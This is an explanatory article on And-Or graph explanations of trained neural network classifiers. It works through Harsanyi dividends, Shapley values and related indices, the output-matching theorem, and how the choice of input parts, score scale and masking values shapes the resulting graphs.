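# And-Or graph explanations of trained neural networks and their parse graphs

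## What an And-Or graph says about a classifier

An And-Or graph explanation is a diagram of how one output of a trained neural network depends on the parts of one input. The parts, such as the words of a sentence, are at the bottom and the output is at the top. Each node in between represents a combination of parts that raises or lowers the output when they occur together, with a number for how much. The network itself contains no such description, only a long chain of arithmetic on unlabeled learned numbers.

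Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) developed the method at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (deep neural networks). The computer vision conference CVPR published the paper in 2023. They took the And-Or graph from earlier computer vision work, which didn't use it to explain networks.

### The score and the masked inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or match a picture of a handwritten digit to one of ten numerals. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers on labelled examples until most of its answers are correct. After training, these numbers stay fixed, even when the explanation method is applied.

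The network gives every class a probability for each input, but the explanation requires a single number, the *score*, written $v$. For classifiers, Ren and colleagues use the log odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that class. The log odds are 0 when $p$ is 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. They suit a method that adds up contributions because, unlike probabilities, they have no upper limit.

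The paper's running example is the sentence "sit down and take it easy". Each word is an *input variable*, a part of the input that is either kept or masked as a whole. An input variable may also be a patch of an image or a column of a data table. Masking a word means replacing it with a neutral stand-in, so that the network runs as usual but ideally receives no information about that word. The papers call the stand-in a baseline value, but *masking value* is a plainer name. A copy of the sentence with some of its words masked is a *masked input*. Keeping or masking each of the six words gives $2^6 = 64$ masked inputs, including the original sentence and the copy with every word masked.

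When "take", "it" and "easy" are all present, the sentence contains the idiom for "calm down", and the score changes by an amount that no smaller group of these words accounts for. Masking any one of them removes that amount. Such a set of input variables is called a *pattern* (the papers also use "interactive concept" and "causal pattern"), and the amount is its *effect*, written $w_S$ for a pattern $S$. In the paper's drawing, {take, it, easy} has an effect of 2.0, an illustrative number that doesn't come from a particular network. If the score is a log odds, an effect of 2.0 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 88%.

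"Easy" may well raise the score by itself, and "take it" may affect it too. Those contributions are counted as separate effects, and $w_S$ is the surplus left after subtracting them. This surplus is called the Harsanyi dividend in game theory.

Ren and colleagues state that "causal" in "causal pattern" refers to how the network's output depends on its input, not to a cause in the world that the data describe. For example, a column for education may raise a network's score for high income whether or not education raises people's incomes.

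### Parts and alternatives in image grammars

The diagram comes from attempts to write a grammar for pictures. A grammar of a language has rules for breaking sentences into phrases and phrases into words. *A Stochastic Grammar of Images* (Zhu and Mumford, 2006) gives similar rules for scenes and objects. One kind of rule, such as A → BCD, splits a thing into parts that must all be present. The other kind, such as B → E | F, lists alternatives, so B takes either the form E or the form F.

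An *And node* represents something that needs all its children. An *Or node* represents something with alternative forms, and Zhu and Mumford describe it as a switch that points to one of its children. An *And-Or graph* arranges these nodes in layers, with the smallest pieces, the terminal nodes, at the bottom. Two nodes can share a child, as cars and trucks share rubber wheels, so the structure is a graph rather than a tree. Judea Pearl had earlier used And-Or graphs for heuristic search, but Zhu and Mumford warn in a footnote that their purpose is quite different.

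In one example, the And-Or graph for a clock has an And node over three parts, which are the hands, the frame and the numbers. Each part has alternatives. There may be three hands, two or none, and the numbers may be Arabic, Roman or missing. These six options alone give nine kinds of clock. The frame multiplies that number because its outer, inner and central rings can each be present or absent. *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding* (2023) uses the frame to show that an And-Or graph is more powerful than a flat list of parts with a few options for each, because its choices can nest.

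A *parse graph* is the part of an And-Or graph that remains after choosing one option at every Or node reached from the top. For one picture of a clock, the choices are two hands, Arabic numbers and a circular frame with only the outer ring. Zhu and Mumford formally define it as a tree of And nodes with sideways links for relations among the parts, such as hands sharing a hinge, rings sharing a centre and numbers lying along radii. They define parsing an image as finding its most probable parse graph.

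Wu, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable R-CNN by Unfolding Latent Structures*, describe how to find the tree part of a parse graph. The procedure starts at the top, keeps the best child of each Or node and both children of each And node (theirs always have two), and stops at the terminal nodes. They built an And-Or graph into an object detector and trained the two together, so their graph is part of the network's design. And-Or graphs are not limited to objects, and *Joint Video and Text Parsing for Understanding Events and Answering Queries* (2013) uses them to represent how events unfold in time and what causes them.

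### The graph of one score, layer by layer

The clock graph describes a whole category of objects, and each parse graph inside it describes one image. Ren and colleagues use the same format, but their whole graph describes one score on one input, and each parse graph inside it describes a single pattern.

For "sit down and take it easy", the bottom layer holds the six words, each on if present and off if masked. The layer above holds *coalitions*, groups of words that several patterns share. Ren and colleagues draw two, α ("sit" and "down") and β ("it" and "easy"). A coalition is an And node, so it is on only when all its words are on. It saves space in the drawing and has no effect unless it is also a pattern.

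The next layer contains the patterns, which are also And nodes, each with its effect. "Take it easy" has two children here, the word "take" and the coalition β. The drawing shows three more patterns: "sit down", which is α; "sit" with "and"; and "sit down" with "it easy", which is α with β. "Sit … and" is not an English phrase, but the definition doesn't require a pattern to make sense to a human reader.

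The root at the top of the graph adds up the effects of all patterns that are on. Ren and colleagues call it a noisy OR node, though it sums its inputs, whereas an Or node in the clock graph chooses one. This sum, including a constant, is the graph's value for the network's score. The constant is the score on the fully masked sentence, which one can think of as the effect of the empty pattern.

One can therefore read off the graph what should happen when words go missing:

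| Words masked | Patterns still on |
|---|---|
| none | "sit down"; "sit … and"; "take it easy"; "sit down … it easy" |
| "take" | "sit down"; "sit … and"; "sit down … it easy" |
| "easy" | "sit down"; "sit … and" |
| "sit" | "take it easy" |

Each row is a prediction that the effects of the patterns in the right-hand column add up to the network's score for that masked input.

The parse graph of "take it easy" is the path from that pattern down to "take" and β, and from β to "it" and "easy". To keep their figures legible, Ren and colleagues colour only one parse graph in each And-Or graph. For some networks trained on census data, they colour the one for the pattern with the largest effect; in another figure, they picked one at random. A parse graph accounts for one pattern's contribution to the score, and the other patterns may push the total the opposite way.

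Each input has its own And-Or graph. Ren and colleagues compare a picture of a cat with a picture of a bus. The pixels of the cat's head may form a pattern with a large effect, while the pixels in the same places in the bus picture will probably have an effect near zero. Word order can matter as much as word choice. They found that in a network trained to judge sentiment, the set {just, not, very, smart} had an effect of −0.715 in "it's just not very smart" and 3.563 in "it's not just very smart".

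Some effects do carry over between sentences. In "it's just not very smart" and "he is just not very smart", the effects of "not", "very" and "smart", alone and in every combination, were identical. This is expected if the masking values agree, because these effects depend only on copies in which all the other words are masked. The three words sit in the same positions in both sentences, so those copies are the same input. Changing the score changes the graph even when the input stays the same, so the log odds of "negative" and the log odds of "neutral" for one review have separate graphs.

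### From a trained network to its graph

There are two ways to extract an And-Or graph from a trained network. Ren and colleagues use only the network's scores on masked inputs, so they could also run their procedure on XGBoost and LightGBM models, which consist of decision trees and have no neurons. *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2018) instead ties the graph's nodes to internal units of an image network.

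Quanshi Zhang and Jie Ren co-wrote both papers, and Song-Chun Zhu, who worked on the image grammar, co-wrote the 2018 one. The graphs in the two papers describe different things, though. A graph built from the outside shows how the score changes when parts of the input are removed or restored. Two networks that gave the same 64 scores for our sentence would get the same graph, even if they worked differently inside.

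The outside method runs as follows.

1. Choose one input, divide it into input variables, and settle on a score and a starting masking value for each variable.
2. Run the network on every masked input and write down the scores. Ren and colleagues cut a handwritten digit into eight parts, which makes 256 runs; their census data have twelve variables, which makes 4,096.
3. Compute from these scores the effect of every combination of input variables. There are as many effects as masked inputs.
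4. Adjust the masking values within a narrow range, so that fewer combinations have large effects, and compute the effects again.
5. Discard weak patterns one at a time, at each turn the one whose removal does least damage to the match between graph and network. What is left are the *salient patterns*, those with large effects compared with the rest. Ren and colleagues report that 10 to 100 of them are enough for most of their networks.
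6. Look for coalitions that recur in the remaining patterns, and give each its own And node for as long as this shortens the description of the whole.
7. Choose a pattern, often the strongest, and trace its parse graph down to the input variables.

Before any patterns are discarded, the graph exactly reproduces the network's score on every masked input. The papers call this property faithfulness, though *output matching* is a more literal name. It is a theorem that holds for any function of the input, including a network with random weights, because one can always choose 64 effects that add up to 64 given scores. Discarding patterns makes the match approximate. The claim that a few dozen patterns can replace thousands and still approximately match the scores is empirical, because the algebra does not guarantee it.

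The method takes a lot of computation because it runs the network on every masked input. Each additional input variable doubles the number of runs, so a sentence of twenty words needs more than a million. Ren and colleagues concede that their method is still far from computationally efficient, and for images they keep the number of variables small by marking the parts by hand.

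## Measuring the effect of each combination of inputs

The effect of a pattern is what it adds to the score beyond what its smaller parts account for. With two input variables, $a$ and $b$, the calculation needs four scores. Let $v(ab)$ be the score with both present, $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ the scores with only one present, and $v(\emptyset)$ the score with everything masked. Restoring $a$ alone changes the score by $v(a)-v(\emptyset)$, and restoring $b$ alone changes it by $v(b)-v(\emptyset)$. If the two did not interact, $v(ab)$ would equal $v(\emptyset)$ plus these two changes. The effect of the pair is the amount by which the real score differs from that sum:

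$$w_{ab}=v(ab)-v(a)-v(b)+v(\emptyset)$$

The formula adds $v(\emptyset)$ at the end because $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ both include this starting level, and subtracting both removes it once too often.

Three variables need another round of corrections:

$$w_{abc}=v(abc)-v(ab)-v(ac)-v(bc)+v(a)+v(b)+v(c)-v(\emptyset)$$

The contribution that $a$ makes alone is included once in $v(abc)$. Subtracting $v(ab)$ and $v(ac)$ removes it twice, so adding $v(a)$ brings its total to zero. The contribution of the pair {b, c} is also included in $v(abc)$, and subtracting $v(bc)$ removes it. Everything cancels in this way except the part that needs all three inputs.

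The general formula, for a pattern $S$ of any order, is the Harsanyi dividend:

$$w_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_T)$$

Here $x_T$ is the masked input that keeps only the variables in $T$, and $|S|$ is the number of variables in $S$. The score on $x_T$ is added if $T$ leaves out an even number of the variables in $S$ and subtracted if it leaves out an odd number. A recursive version is easier to use by hand. In that version, the effect of $S$ is the score with only the variables in $S$ present, minus the effects of all smaller subsets of $S$, including the empty one.

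In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a bird whose forehead, eyes and beak form one pattern and whose eyes and beak alone form another. Without the subtraction, the sum would count the smaller pattern's contribution twice.

The formula comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide what they earn together. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, traces the idea to John Harsanyi, who in 1959 assigned each group of players a positive or negative dividend for its members to share. For a network, the input variables are the players and the score is the earnings. Game theorists set the earnings of the empty group to zero, but a network usually gives a fully masked input a nonzero score. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) calls the formula the Möbius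 transform and cites a 1964 work by Rota, while *shapiq* (2024) lists "internal interaction index" as another name.

### An example with three inputs

Suppose a network gives the invented scores below. The third column contains the effects, and the last shows how the recursive version produces them.

| Present | Score | Effect | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | the score itself |
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 |
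| b | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 |
| a, b | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 |
| a, c | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 |
| b, c | 2 | 2 | 2 − 0 |
| a, b, c | 5 | 2 | 5 − 1 − 2 |

The long formula gives the same result for the last row: 5 − 1 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 2. Only three effects are nonzero: 1 for $a$, 2 for {b, c}, and 2 for {a, b, c}.

The pair $\{a, b\}$ has a score of 1 but an effect of 0, because the whole score comes from $a$ and adding $b$ changes nothing while $c$ is masked. With $a$ masked, $b$ and $c$ together add 2 to the score. With $a$ present, they add 4, raising the score from 1 to 5. The presence of $a$ therefore raises their joint contribution by 2, which is the three-way effect.

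Adding the effects of all patterns that are on gives the correct score for each of the eight combinations of inputs. The sum is 1 for $a$ alone, {a, b} and {a, c}, because only the pattern $a$ is on. It is 2 for {b, c}, and 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 when all three inputs are present. For $b$ alone, $c$ alone or no inputs, it is 0.

### Sharing the effects among single inputs

Many explanation methods give one number to each input variable instead of one to each combination. The best-known such number is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The variables of a fully masked input can be restored one by one in any order. The Shapley value of variable $i$ is the change in the score when $i$ is restored, averaged over all possible orders.

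The effects make this average easy to work out. In any given order, a pattern switches on at the moment its last member arrives, and its whole effect is credited to that member. Over all orders, each member is last equally often. A pattern of order $m$ therefore gives each member $1/m$ of its effect:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{w_S}{|S|}$$

Ren and colleagues give a longer proof of the same formula and credit the result to Harsanyi. In the example, $a$ gets its own effect of 1 plus a third of the three-way effect, for a total of 1 + 2/3 = 5/3. Variable $b$ gets half of the pair's effect plus a third of the three-way effect, which is also 1 + 2/3 = 5/3. By symmetry, $c$ gets 5/3 too, and the three values add up to the full score of 5.

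These equal values hide a very unequal structure. Here is the example next to two other sets of effects with the same Shapley values:

| Nonzero effects | Score with a masked | Score with b masked | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: 1; {b, c}: 2; {a, b, c}: 2 | 2 | 1 | 5/3 each |
| a: 5/3; b: 5/3; c: 5/3 | 10/3 | 10/3 | 5/3 each |
| {a, b, c}: 5 | 0 | 0 | 5/3 each |

In the second row the inputs act independently, and in the third none of them has any effect without the other two. The Shapley values alone do not distinguish these cases, or show that masking $b$ in the first row lowers the score more than masking $a$, because three numbers cannot in general determine eight scores.

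Dividends can also be shared unequally. Dehez describes weighted Shapley values, which divide each dividend in fixed proportions that may favour some players. The dividends themselves are the same whichever proportions are used.

Between single inputs and full patterns there are indices that give numbers to small groups. The Shapley interaction index of a group $T$ treats the group as one block. Every pattern that contains $T$ divides its effect equally between the block and each of its other members:

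$$I(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus T}\frac{w_{S\cup T}}{|S|+1}$$

where $N$ is the set of all input variables. For {b, c} in the example, this gives the pair's own 2 plus half of the three-way effect, so 3. For {a, b} it gives 1, although the pair's own effect is 0, because half of the three-way effect still goes to the block.

The Shapley-Taylor index assigns values only to groups of inputs up to a chosen size $k$. Groups smaller than $k$ keep only their own effect. The index splits the effect of each group larger than $k$ equally among that group's subsets of size $k$. With $k=2$, each of the three pairs receives 2/3 from the three-way effect. The final values are 1 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and for $c$, 8/3 for {b, c}, and 2/3 for each of the other two pairs. These values add up to the score, 5, whereas the Shapley interaction indices generally do not add up to the score.

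Ren and colleagues take these links as a sign that the effects they define are the basic components of the older measures. That is correct as algebra, but some link is unsurprising. The effects determine every score, so anything computed by adding and subtracting scores is also a weighted sum of effects, and the proofs give the specific weights.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

The example reproduced all eight scores, and Theorem 1 in the paper by Ren and colleagues asserts that this always works. Keep all $2^n$ combinations of the $n$ input variables as patterns, and give each its Harsanyi dividend. Then, for every set $S$ of present variables,

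$$v(x_S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}w_T$$

The theorem adds that no other assignment of effects has this property.

For the first part, replacing each $w_T$ on the right by its definition leaves a sum of scores. The score of a proper subset $L$ of $S$ occurs once for every $T$ that contains $L$ and lies within $S$, and its sign depends on whether $T$ has an even or odd number of variables beyond $L$. Given a variable $i$ that is in $S$ but not in $L$, these sets $T$ fall into pairs that differ only in whether they contain $i$. The two sets in each pair have opposite signs, so their contributions cancel. The score of $S$ itself occurs only once, when $T=S$, so it is all that remains. Ren and colleagues get the same result from the binomial theorem, since the signs add up to $(1-1)^d=0$ when $S$ has $d$ more variables than $L$.

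Written out for the pair {b, c}, the sum is

$$v(\emptyset)+[v(b)-v(\emptyset)]+[v(c)-v(\emptyset)]+[v(bc)-v(b)-v(c)+v(\emptyset)]=v(bc)$$

The second part of the proof works up from the smallest sets to show that no other numbers reproduce every score. On the fully masked input, only the empty pattern is on, so its effect must equal $v(\emptyset)$. With only $a$ present, two patterns are on, and the effect of the empty pattern is already known, so the score determines the effect of $a$. Each later masked input likewise adds exactly one unknown, the effect of the full set of variables present. In the example, changing the effect of {a, b} from 0 to 0.5 would make the sum for the input with $a$ and $b$ present 1.5 instead of 1. The other effects in that sum couldn't change to compensate, because the inputs with fewer variables present already fix them.

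This result is much older than neural network explanation. Dehez attributes it to Shapley's 1953 paper, which uses unanimity games. In such a game, a group earns 1 if it includes every member of some fixed set $T$ and 0 otherwise. An And node behaves the same way. Shapley showed that every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, and the weights are the dividends. *Faith-Shap* (2022) states the same result for any function on subsets. In *Learning to Understand* (2024), the And nodes are products of variables that are 1 when present and 0 when masked, and the representation is unique because these products are linearly independent. Ren and colleagues add the application to a network's scores on masked inputs, with the dividends as causal effects in a graph.

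### What the proof does not use

The proof doesn't depend on any property of networks, so it also holds for eight rolls of a die. If the score column of the table above contained the rolls 3, 6, 1, 4, 2, 2, 5 and 4, from top to bottom, the effects would be 3, 3, −2, 1, −2, −5, 3 and 3. These effects reproduce every roll exactly, but they don't explain how the die produced the rolls.

The same point applies to real networks. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) extracted effects during training and before it, when the weights were still random. They used a version of the method that includes OR interactions, in which a group acts when at least one member is present. Before training, most of the strength was in patterns of medium order, with little in those of very low or very high order. They attribute these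 patterns to noise in the output and expect them to generalise poorly. The concentration at medium order is probably due partly to the number of possible patterns, since ten variables have 252 subsets of size five but only ten of size one and one of size ten. The effects match the scores as exactly before training as after it, so an exact match cannot by itself be evidence of anything the network learned.

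The theorem guarantees equal outputs only on the masked copies of one original input, under one choice of masking values. It does not cover a reworded sentence or a second photograph of the same cat. Ren and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that this match guarantees the graph "encodes the same logic" as the network.

They also write that the graph can predict the network's outputs on randomly masked inputs. If the graph includes all $2^n$ effects, this is prediction only in a weak sense, because computing the effects already required running the network on every one of those inputs. The predictions are a real test only when the graph has far fewer patterns.

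Individual effects can also be unreliable despite an exact match. Computing an effect of order $m$ involves adding and subtracting $2^m$ scores, so errors in the scores can accumulate. If the scores have independent random errors of the same typical size, the effect's typical error is $2^{m/2}$ times as large, or 32 times for a pattern of ten variables. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which applies the method to language models, warns that small noise in the output may significantly change the effects, especially those of high order. The paper follows earlier work in learning a small noise term and removing it before computing the effects.

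Besides the theorem, Ren and colleagues list seven axioms that the effects satisfy:

- Efficiency: all effects together add up to the score on the original input.
- Linearity: if one score is the sum of two others, its effects are the sums of theirs.
- Dummy: a variable that always adds the same separate amount forms no patterns with other variables.
- Symmetry: two variables that change the score identically in every context have equal effects in combination with the same other variables.
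- Anonymity: relabelling the variables does not change the effects.
- Recursion: adding a variable to a pattern gives the pattern's effect with that variable present, minus its effect with the variable masked.
- Interaction distribution: if the score is a fixed amount when all of $T$ is present and 0 otherwise, then $T$ gets that amount and every other set gets 0.

The dummy axiom needs a small correction. As printed, it also applies to the pattern containing only the dummy variable, which would force that variable's own effect to zero. The proof works only for patterns that include at least one other variable. The printed condition also requires the score to be zero when every input is masked, which is rarely true of log odds.

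Ren and colleagues present the axioms as further evidence that the effects are trustworthy. The axioms are good reasons to prefer this formula to an arbitrary one. Linearity, for instance, means that averaging two networks' scores also averages their effects. But all seven axioms follow from the formula alone, so the die satisfies them too. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) credits the first axiom to Harsanyi's work of 1963.

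### Other ways to write the same scores

The uniqueness in Theorem 1 depends on choosing to write the score as a sum of AND patterns, each of which is fully on or fully off. Other families of terms are just as complete, and each has its own unique set of weights.

Fourier terms are the standard alternative. Instead of switching off when a member is masked, a Fourier term changes sign, once for every masked member. To rebuild a score, one adds all the terms with their current signs. A third family uses patterns of absence, which switch on when all their members are masked, so the calculation starts from the complete input and works downwards. It applies the Harsanyi formula to the same eight scores, with masked and present exchanged. *shapiq* links this reversed game to what it calls the Co-Möbius transform. For the example, the three families have these weights:

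| Combination | AND patterns | Fourier terms | Patterns of absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5/4 | 5 |
| a | 1 | 3/4 | −3 |
| b | 0 | 3/4 | −4 |
| c | 0 | 3/4 | −4 |
| a, b | 0 | 1/4 | 2 |
| a, c | 0 | 1/4 | 2 |
| b, c | 2 | 3/4 | 4 |
| a, b, c | 2 | 1/4 | −2 |

Each column reproduces all eight scores. For example, when only $a$ is present, the absence patterns for none, $b$, $c$ and $\{b, c\}$ add up to 5 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 1. A reader would conclude from the first column that $b$ does nothing alone and that the network relies on three combinations, but from either other column that eight combinations are active and that $b$ is at least as important as $a$.

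AND patterns give the shortest description here because the example was built from them. Fourier terms give a shorter description for other scores, such as one that is 1 when an even number of the three inputs is masked and −1 when an odd number is masked. A single Fourier term describes this score completely, while the AND description needs all eight effects: −1 for the empty pattern, 2 for each single input, −4 for each pair and 8 for the triple. The number of patterns a network appears to use therefore depends partly on which family of patterns the analyst chose.

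Even the Shapley interaction indices can serve as a complete family if one computes them for every subset, including the empty one. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) describes them as an invertible transform and gives the inverse, which recovers the original scores by a weighted sum of the indices instead of a plain sum.

In the newer work from Shanghai, fixing the family of effects no longer makes the set of effects unique. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, explain a score by AND and OR interactions together and call the exact match "universal matching". This gives about twice as many effects as scores, so many different sets of effects fit. For example, a score that is 1 whenever at least one of two inputs is present can be explained by one OR effect of 1, or by three AND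 effects, 1 for each input and −1 for the pair.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes how the method chooses one explanation. It splits each score into an AND part, $0.5\,v(x_T)+\gamma_T$, and an OR part, $0.5\,v(x_T)-\gamma_T$, where $\gamma_T$ is a free number for each masked input. Any choice of these numbers reproduces the scores, because they cancel in the sum. The method then searches for the numbers that minimize the sum of the absolute effects. The resulting explanation is the most compact one the search found, but the theorem doesn't uniquely determine it.

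The theorem therefore can't justify choosing AND patterns, and the best argument for them is that they are easy to test. Masking any member of a pattern should remove the pattern's entire effect, which anyone can check by running the network. An AND effect also uses only the $2^{|S|}$ scores in which everything outside the pattern is masked, whereas each Fourier term averages over all $2^n$. This is a drawback for small patterns. In a table with twelve columns, the effect of a pair is computed from only four inputs, each with at least ten columns masked. Such inputs are unlike ordinary data, so the effect depends heavily on how the network responds to the masking values.

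## Choosing the input parts, the score and the masking values

Before computing any effect, an analyst chooses how to divide the input into variables, which number to record as the score, and what to put in place of a masked part. Each choice can add patterns to the graph, remove them or change their size. Theorem 1 holds whatever the analyst chooses, so an exact match with the network's scores can't be used to decide between the options.

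### Cutting the input into parts

Unlike sentences and tables, images have no ready-made parts. Besides cutting digits into eight pieces by hand, Ren and colleagues marked the parts of faces to explain a network that judges whether a person in a photograph wears glasses. They observe that the strongest patterns in the faces usually fitted human cognition. Some of that fit comes from marking the parts by hand, because a combination of nose and eyes looks meaningful once a person has outlined each.

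Zhang and colleagues used nine facial parts for the same task in 2026: forehead, left eye, right eye, nose, left cheek, right cheek, mouth, chin and hair. The glasses are not a separate part, so a graph over these parts can show that the eyes and nose act together but cannot separate the frame from the face behind it. For three-dimensional scans of motorbikes, they refined six labelled parts into nine, for example by separating the front wheel from the back wheel. If both wheels had been a single part, no graph could have shown a pattern containing only the front wheel and the handle.

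For language models, the researchers picked ten words or phrases from each prompt by hand and masked each phrase as a whole. If "take it easy" is one variable, the idiom becomes a pattern of order 1, and its effect also includes any effects the three words have singly or in pairs. The order of a pattern therefore depends on how the prompt is divided into variables as well as on the network.

In the three-input example from the previous section, the effects were 1 for $a$, 2 for {b, c} and 2 for {a, b, c}. Merging $b$ and $c$ into one variable keeps the same three numbers but lowers the highest order from three to two. Merging $a$ and $b$ instead leaves two patterns, with an effect of 1 for the merged variable by itself and 4 for the merged variable together with $c$. Merging adds up the effects of all old patterns that contain the same variables after the merge, so effects with opposite signs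 can cancel.

For image networks, Zhang and colleagues also leave much of the image out of the graph. They take a feature map, the grid of numbers that an early layer computes from the image, and divide it into 25 blocks. They use the ten blocks with the largest average activation as input variables, and mask a block by overwriting it with a fixed vector. The other 15 blocks are never masked.

No node in such a graph can stand for any of those 15 blocks. If a network recognises a ship partly by the sea around it, and the sea lies in blocks with weak activation, the sea's separate contribution goes into the graph's constant and its joint contribution with the funnel is counted as part of the funnel's effect. In the three-input example, keeping $a$ present throughout would raise the effect of {b, c} from 2 to 4, and a reader would credit $b$ and $c$ alone with the extra 2, which also needs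 $a$.

A block can have a large activation without being important for the class, so the ten chosen blocks may miss evidence that the network relies on. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also measured how average scores change as masked parts are restored. For that experiment they used all 25 blocks but merged neighbours to get 13 variables, so the results describe a different set of variables from the ten in the graphs.

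Ren and colleagues also suggest saving time by ignoring patterns between distant parts. That would rule out in advance any graph that shows a network recognising a bicycle by its two wheels.

### Choosing the score

Zhang and colleagues write that the analyst can specify the score by hand, and that typical options for classifiers are the log odds and the *logit*. The logit is the raw number that the network computes for a class before it turns the numbers for all classes into probabilities.

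The logit concerns one class alone, while the log odds compare that class with all the others. In a network with only two classes, cat and dog, a patch of fur might raise both logits by 2. The log odds would not change, because for two classes they are the difference between the logits. A graph of the cat logit would therefore show evidence for furry animals in general, while a graph of the log odds would show what separates cats from dogs.

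A probability is also a possible score, but converting log odds to probabilities is a nonlinear change of scale, which can create or remove patterns. Here are two invented networks with two input variables each:

| Network and score | Neither present | Only a | Only b | Both | Effect of {a, b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, log odds | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0 |
| First, probability | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.31 |
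| Second, log odds | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Second, probability | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 |

In the first network, each variable multiplies the odds by nine whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction in the log odds. On the probability scale, the first variable added raises the probability by 40 percentage points and the second by only 9, because the probability is already close to 1. This ceiling appears in the graph as a negative pattern. The second network has a positive pattern in the log odds and none on the probability scale.

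Both scales are valid, but there is a good reason to prefer log odds. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their effects on the log odds add. A pattern that appears on only one scale depends on the choice of scale as well as on the network.

In a footnote to their tables on word order, Ren and colleagues give the score as the probability of positive sentiment, but the tables list an effect of 6.568 for "smart" and −13.481 for {not, smart}. If the score were a probability, the effect of a single word would be the difference between two probabilities, so its magnitude could not exceed 1, and that of a pair could not exceed 2. These numbers must come from another scale, probably log odds or logits.

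### What stands for an absent part

An effect measures the difference made by using the actual input instead of the masking values. In Ren and colleagues' graphs for data tables, an arrow on each column shows whether its value is above or below the masking value. If the masking value for age is the average age, the graph shows the effect of a person being 55 rather than the average age.

A variable whose actual value equals its masking value has no effect in any pattern, because masking it changes nothing. For handwritten digits, Ren and colleagues start from black as the masking value, which is also the background color. With black as the masking value, the graph cannot include the empty space on the left of a 3, even though that space helps distinguish a 3 from an 8.

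Instead of using zero, or black, analysts can replace a variable with its average over the dataset or blur the part of the image they want to hide. For language models, Zhang and colleagues replace the numbers that encode a word with a baseline embedding, a fixed set of numbers intended to carry no information. For the motorbike scans, they move all points of a masked part to the centre of the object.

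All of these masking values can fail in two ways, which Ren and colleagues illustrate with a bird's head in their paper on absence states. If blurring leaves the forehead partly visible, masking it removes only some of the combined effect of the forehead, eyes and beak, and the rest is counted as an effect of the eyes and beak alone. If masking turns all three parts black, they may form a black line that the network reacts to as a new pattern.

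The paper also includes an example in which the number of patterns depends on the masking values. The score is $(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$, and the input has $x_p=3$ and $x_q=4$. The table gives the effects under two choices of masking values from the paper and, for comparison, under masking values of zero.

| Pattern | Masking values 2 and 3 | Masking values 1 and 1 | Masking values 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
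| none | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| p | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| q | 0 | −3 | −8 |
| p, q | 1 | 6 | 12 |

Each column adds up to 1, the score of the original input, and exactly reproduces the score on all of its own masked inputs. Output matching therefore cannot show which masking values are right.

Ren and colleagues regard 2 and 3 as the correct masking values because they reduce the formula to one pattern. They prove that for a product of this kind, getting $m$ values wrong can produce up to $2^m$ patterns. But "correct" here means "giving the simplest description". Someone who multiplied out the formula to $x_px_q-3x_p-2x_q+6$ could equally call zero the natural choice, since the four effects in the last column are then the terms of the formula.

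### Learning the masking values

If the right masking values are those that give the fewest patterns, one can search for them. In the And-Or graph paper, Ren and colleagues minimise

$$L(r,\Omega)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\Big[v(x_S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;T\in\Omega}w_T\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_{T\in\Omega}|w_T|$$

where $r$ is the list of masking values, $\Omega$ is the set of patterns in the graph and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term measures how badly the graph matches the scores, and the second adds up the absolute sizes of the effects. As long as the graph keeps all patterns, the first term is zero for any masking values, so changing $r$ affects only the second.

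The search starts at the average of each variable and must stay close to it:

$$(r_i-\bar{x}_i)^2\le 0.01\cdot\mathrm{Var}(x_i)$$

An input's masking value can shift by at most a tenth of that input's standard deviation. If the ages in a dataset have a standard deviation of 14 years, the masking value for age can move by up to 1.4 years.

Without the limit, the search could reach a useless solution in which every masking value equals the actual value in the input. All masked inputs would then be identical to the original, every effect except the constant would be zero, and a graph with no patterns would match the scores perfectly. Ren and colleagues call learning the masking values the "safest" way to simplify the graph because the mismatch stays at zero throughout, but by Theorem 1 the mismatch is zero for any masking values.

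Even within the limit, the learned masking values usually gave fewer strong patterns than the averages did on 20 inputs from a dataset of TV news. As learning went on, the graph needed fewer patterns to reach 70% on the paper's measure of how much it explains. The network did not change, so this reduction comes from the explanation method. A claim that a network relies on few patterns is more convincing if the count is also low with the unadjusted averages.

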